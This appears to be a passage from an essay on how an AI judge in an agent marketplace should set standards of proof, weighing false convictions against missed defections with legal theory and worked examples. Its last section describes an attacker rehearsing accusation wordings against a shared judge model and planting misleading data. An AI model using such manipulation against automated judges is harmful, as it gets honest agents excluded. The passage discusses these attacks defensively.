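In the donation game, when J wrongly clears a defector, the next donor loses 1 and the defector gains 5, so the group is 4 better off than if J had convicted. A missed defection does harm only because agents learn that they can refuse to help and still receive help. J therefore can't calculate *D* without estimating how agents will respond to its verdicts.

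Kaplow considers the effect of a court requiring slightly weaker evidence. The expected sanction, which is the chance of punishment times its size, would rise both for people who do harm and for people whose harmless acts look similar. Some of the first group would be deterred, and some of the second would give up a useful activity, which Kaplow calls chilling. At the best standard, the benefit of the extra deterrence from a small change would equal the loss from the extra chilling.

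In one of his examples, the expected sanction for a harmful act rises from 100 to 110. This deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act, or about 105 on average. If the act does 300 of harm to others, society gains about 195 for each act deterred. In another example, the expected sanction for a harmless act rises from 10 to 12, and society loses about 11 for each act discouraged. On these figures, accepting weaker evidence is worthwhile unless it discourages about 18 or more harmless acts for each harmful one it deters.

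Kaplow counts only the benefit that a harmless act brings to whoever performs it. In a reputation system, an honest agent that stops helping strangers for fear of a false conviction also deprives those strangers of help. Deterring harmless acts therefore does more harm than he calculates, which favours a higher standard of proof than the one he derives.

But a stricter standard doesn't always protect honest agents. Suppose 100 defections a month lead to investigations, and J convicts an honest agent in 5 per cent of these investigations, or five a month. A stricter standard might cut the error rate to 2 per cent but weaken deterrence so much that defections rise to 300 a month, and J then convicts six honest agents. Kaplow considers it plausible that this sometimes happens when investigations start from a known harm.

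He also shows that a court's record of right and wrong convictions is a poor measure of its quality. If a system deters all wrongdoing, the few convictions it produces are all mistakes, whereas a court that convicts at random never convicts an innocent person if everyone is guilty. A marketplace therefore shouldn't choose its judge only by the share of past convictions that were correct.

The objection is weaker when J's task is to advise a client whether to hire A. Kaplow has a separate rule for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to grant a licence, and it is closer to the threshold rule. Under Kaplow's rule, J would weigh how likely A is to cheat, how much the client would lose if A did, and how much the client would gain if A didn't. A client with a $5 job can therefore hire an agent that a client with a $5,000 job should avoid, even on the same evidence.

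Kaplow admits that his own rule needs a lot of information, because a court would have to know how many people are close to changing their behaviour. A marketplace could at least try two standards of proof on different groups of agents and count the defections and the honest agents that leave under each. Until it has these figures, it can use the threshold rule with rough values of *F* and *D* and check whether behaviour changes as expected.

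### Which mistake does more harm

For an agent deciding whether to help, the two errors are equally discouraging. Let *x* be the share of helpers that J wrongly marks bad and *y* the share of unjustified refusals that J misses. Over the two rounds of the donation game, helping is worth (1 − *x*)*b* − *c* and refusing is worth *yb*. Helping pays only if

*x* + *y* < 1 − *c*/*b*

Each extra percentage point of either error reduces the margin by the same amount, so an argument that one error is worse needs a reason other than its effect on the margin.

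When nearly everyone cooperates, a judge assesses many more helpers than defectors, so wrongly convicting 5 per cent of helpers does much more damage than wrongly clearing 5 per cent of defectors. Each false conviction deprives an agent of help it has earned. Under rules such as image scoring, it can also lead to bad marks for others who refuse to help that agent.

Accusers can also abuse a weak standard. Kaplow mentions the familiar argument that demanding strong evidence makes it harder for police and prosecutors to pursue a regime's opponents. In a reputation system, any rival can start a case, and the rival may know much more than A does about how J works.

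Missed defections also do harm, because they reward exploitation and hurt other agents. Ross discusses the philosopher Larry Laudan, who argued that innocent people also suffer when courts free dangerous offenders. Laudan claimed that Americans were much more likely to become victims of a violent repeat offender than of a false conviction, and suggested convicting at around 65 per cent confidence. Critics have attacked his statistics. Ross adds that, if crime got bad enough, the same reasoning would justify imprisoning people on mere suspicion.

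Laudan's argument is harder to dismiss when a reputation is at stake, because a bad mark is much milder than prison and an honest agent may well worry more about cheats than about framers. But a client that suspects A can protect itself by withholding payment until A delivers, whereas a framed agent can't make anyone hire it. Ross also thinks a criminal verdict should give people who haven't seen the evidence good reason to believe it. If J convicted agents that were 41 per cent likely to be guilty, anyone who trusted those verdicts would be wrong more often than right.

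J could try to avoid both mistakes by giving agents the benefit of the doubt and punishing proven defectors harshly. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (Murase, 2024) analyses a donation game in which donors can also pay *α* to make a recipient lose *β*. J notices only a share *ξ* of defections and mistakes the rest for help. If J makes no other errors, withholding help from defectors sustains cooperation when *ξb* > *c*. Punishing them as well sustains it when *ξ*(*b* + *β*) > *c* and *b* + *β* > *α*.

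Let *c* be 1, *b* 1.25 and *ξ* 30 per cent. Without punishment, the expected loss from defecting is 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375, less than the 1 a defector saves, so cooperation collapses. With a punishment of 3.75, the expected loss is 0.3 × (1.25 + 3.75) = 1.5, so cooperation survives even though J misses seven defections in ten. Few agents then defect, so donors seldom punish anyone.

This depends on J almost never giving a bad mark to an agent that deserves a good one. If J assigns the wrong mark with probability *μ*, the average payoff in each encounter is

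(1 − *μ*)(*b* − *c*) − *μ*(*α* + *β*)

If punishing costs 1, the payoff is 0.20 when *μ* is 1 per cent, compared with 0.25 if J makes no such mistakes. At 5 per cent the payoff is zero, so the agents would do just as well if they all refused to help each other.

The errors Murase considers are accidental, and framing would make the problem worse. Harsh punishment gives M more to gain from each false conviction, and M could easily push the error rate past the point where cooperation stops being worthwhile. So harsh punishment is safest when J relies on evidence that M can't fake. When evidence is easy to fake, J can copy the other half of Murase's policy and treat agents it is unsure about as good.

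### When defectors claim to have been framed

If J takes framing seriously, every defector will say that it was framed. In the earlier example, 450 defectors and 656 honest agents have the same evidence against them. If they all claim to have been framed, the claim doesn't help J tell them apart, and the chance of guilt stays at 41 per cent. If J acquitted every agent that made the claim, J would never convict anyone.

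J should therefore ask for evidence that an honest agent can supply more easily than a defector, such as the missing notice, a receipt or a witness with no ties to A. Suppose 60 per cent of honest agents can supply it and 5 per cent of defectors can fake it.

| | Defectors | Honest agents | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support their claim | about 23 | about 393 | 5% |
| Can't support it | about 428 | about 262 | 62% |

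If wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are equally bad, J should acquit the agents in the first row and convict those in the second. It then makes about 285 mistakes, compared with 450 if it acquitted everyone. But it also convicts 262 honest agents that it would have acquitted if it had never asked for a defence. When most honest agents can prove their innocence, the ones that can't do so look guiltier, so J should check whether A had access to the proof before convicting it.

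A defector could also prepare an excuse in advance by using a second identity to post a clumsy false accusation against itself. After exposing the lie, it could dismiss later true complaints as part of the same campaign. J can guard against this by judging each complaint on its own evidence, since A may have cheated a client even if an earlier complaint against it was forged.

### Verdicts between guilty and not guilty

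J can reach a verdict between full trust and exclusion. PeerReview separates suspected nodes from exposed ones, and a few legal systems have had intermediate verdicts too. Ross describes Scotland's "not proven" verdict, which frees the accused just as "not guilty" does. The Scottish government was seeking to abolish it when he wrote. Israeli courts can acquit "on the basis of doubt", which may reduce the accused's right to compensation for imprisonment. Under the older *ius commune* of continental Europe, judges who were only fairly sure of guilt could impose a lighter punishment, which could still be exile.

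Picinali's *Justice In-Between* uses decision theory to argue that a system with several verdicts can be better than one with two. But the intermediate measure has to be well chosen. Half a penalty that does half the harm to an honest agent and prevents half the harm from a defector never beats the better of the two ordinary verdicts, because its expected harm is the average of theirs.

J could let A keep working but have its clients' payments held in escrow until it delivers. If escrow does an honest agent a fifth as much harm as a conviction and prevents three fifths of the harm that a defector would do, its expected harm with *F* = *D* = 1 is 0.2(1 − *p*) + 0.4*p*. That is lower than the expected harm of acquitting when *p* is above 25 per cent, and of convicting when *p* is below 67 per cent. At 41 per cent, the expected harm is 0.41 for acquitting, 0.59 for convicting and 0.28 for escrow.

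M then needs less evidence to hurt A, since 25 per cent is enough. The harm stays small if the measure is temporary, doesn't add up over several accusations and isn't published as a mark against A. Ross notes that an intermediate verdict can give official approval to the stigma attached to the accused. Clients might avoid every agent labelled "not proven", which would give M nearly everything it wanted from a conviction.

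A third verdict also lets a hesitant judge avoid choosing between guilt and innocence. Ross cites studies suggesting that juries are less likely to convict when "not proven" is available. The verdict was more than twice as common in rape cases as in others, and one objection to it is that too many guilty people escape. The same could happen when two agents deal with each other without a witness, leaving most victims with neither a conviction nor an explanation.

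### Expiry, hearings and appeals

Letting marks expire limits the damage from false ones that nobody discovers. Suppose M has a 1 per cent chance each month of getting a false mark onto A's record. If marks are permanent, A has a 45 per cent chance of carrying at least one after five years. If they lapse after six months, the chance at any time is about 6 per cent. An agent that defects every month and gets caught nine times in ten would still almost always carry a mark. Expiry also helps a defector that cheats once for a large sum and then waits, so marks should last longer when more money is at stake.

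A hearing lets A answer before J publishes anything, which matters because clients may leave as soon as they see an accusation. But it also delays warnings about real defectors. J could freeze only the disputed payment during the hearing, so that M gains little from the accusation itself and a defector can't take the money.

An appeal helps most when A has new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a calculation by Norman Fenton and Martin Neil about Sally Clark, a mother accused of murdering two sons who might have died of natural causes. The evidence at her trial, including bruising and the absence of any sign of disease, brought the probability of guilt to 70 per cent. New evidence at the appeal showed that one son had been ill, and the probability fell to 0.5 per cent. An appeal judge can recalculate like this only if J has kept the evidence.

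### Corroboration

J could also require a second source before convicting. If the second source had the same error rates as the first and erred independently of it, two matching reports would be very strong evidence. But a second source that copies the first adds nothing, as with the weather stations that shared a feed.

Framing causes the same problem whenever M can fake both sources. The table continues the example in which attackers frame 5 per cent of honest agents, and assumes that their fakes always work.

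| What attackers can fake | Chance of guilt with one source | Chance of guilt when two sources agree |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 70% | 99% |
| Only the first source | 41% | 97% |
| Both sources | 41% | 46% |

A second source raises the probability enough for the criminal standard if M can't reach it, but barely helps if M can fake it. A hundred more sources from the same set of false identities wouldn't help either. Ross lists independent verification among the safeguards that criminal courts could use more often, but notes that each one also makes it harder to convict the guilty. A victim cheated in private may have no second source.

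### Penalties for failed accusations

Penalizing agents for accusations that J rejects would make M less likely to accuse A. But it would also penalize honest victims, since J will reject some true complaints.

Suppose a victim gets $10 in compensation if J upholds its complaint, and J upholds half of all true complaints. The victim will report only if the penalty for a rejected complaint is below $10. Suppose also that false accusations succeed one time in five and that each success is worth $20 to M. M's expected gain before penalties is $4 per accusation, and it pays the penalty four times in five, so any penalty above $5 deters it. A penalty of $7 would therefore stop M without deterring victims. But if A's exclusion were worth $100 to M, the penalty would have to exceed $25, and honest victims would not report.

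If J becomes stricter and upholds only a quarter of true complaints, victims stay silent whenever the penalty for a failed complaint is above about $3.33. A community that demands more proof and also punishes failed complaints makes victims more likely to lose, then penalizes them for losing.

Ross cites a government report claiming that less than 2 per cent of sexual offence complaints in England and Wales lead to a conviction. Most of the others never reach a trial, and many may be true but impossible to prove. If every complaint without a conviction counted as a failed accusation, nearly all complainants would face the penalty.

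J should therefore penalise an accuser only for a lie that J can prove, and apply the same threshold rule to the accuser as to A. In the running example, the chance that A defected is 41 per cent and the chance that somebody framed A is 43 per cent. If a wrongful conviction is as bad as a wrongful acquittal, J should convict neither A nor its accuser. M can exploit this by making accusations that J cannot disprove, such as complaints about rude service, so J still needs to limit how much such complaints can lower A's score.

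### Judges that share a model

An AI judge can decide a case in seconds, and many marketplaces may use the same one. Both affect how much proof the judge should require, although the evidence that they affect framing is still indirect.

Speed helps M rehearse an accusation. If M has access to J's model, it can privately test different wordings and submit one that works. In the stories about personal conflicts discussed earlier, an irrelevant detail changed about 8 per cent of verdicts. If each new wording had an independent 8 per cent chance of turning an acquittal into a conviction, M would have a 95 per cent chance of success after 36 attempts. This would work less often in clear cases than in close ones. J can make rehearsal harder by keeping its exact instructions secret and by having a separate program restate each accusation in neutral terms before J judges it.

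Human courts have to limit hearings and appeals, but an AI judge could work fast enough to ask A for its side in every case and review every conviction automatically. Ross's objection that such safeguards let more guilty parties escape would still apply, and some cases would still be slow because A's owner might take days to find a missing receipt.

A review by the same model may only repeat the mistake. Suppose five judges each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly convicting A, and J follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single judge.

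AI judges seem to make the same mistakes, since the odd data feed and the incomplete register described earlier each misled several models. J should therefore use models from different companies, but should not count their agreement as independent evidence when M may have planted something that would mislead them all.

A false conviction also does more harm when marketplaces share a model. If ten marketplaces use independent judges and one of them wrongly convicts A, A can keep working in the other nine. If all ten send the same file to the same model, A may be excluded from all of them at once, and a second opinion from another marketplace won't help. Missed defections do more harm too, because a defector that the model wrongly acquits can cheat in all ten. But its victims can report new evidence each time it cheats, while an excluded agent gets no more jobs to show it is honest. This is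 a reason to set *F* higher relative to *D* when all the marketplaces use one model as judge.

A high threshold is useful only if J's probabilities are realistic. In the tests described earlier, AI judges named the culprit correctly less than 91 per cent of the time, so J shouldn't assume that a model's stated confidence is accurate. J can test its own confidence by mixing in cases with known answers, including framed agents and cases in which nobody defected. If the model is right only 70 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent confidence, J should use 70 per cent in the threshold rule.
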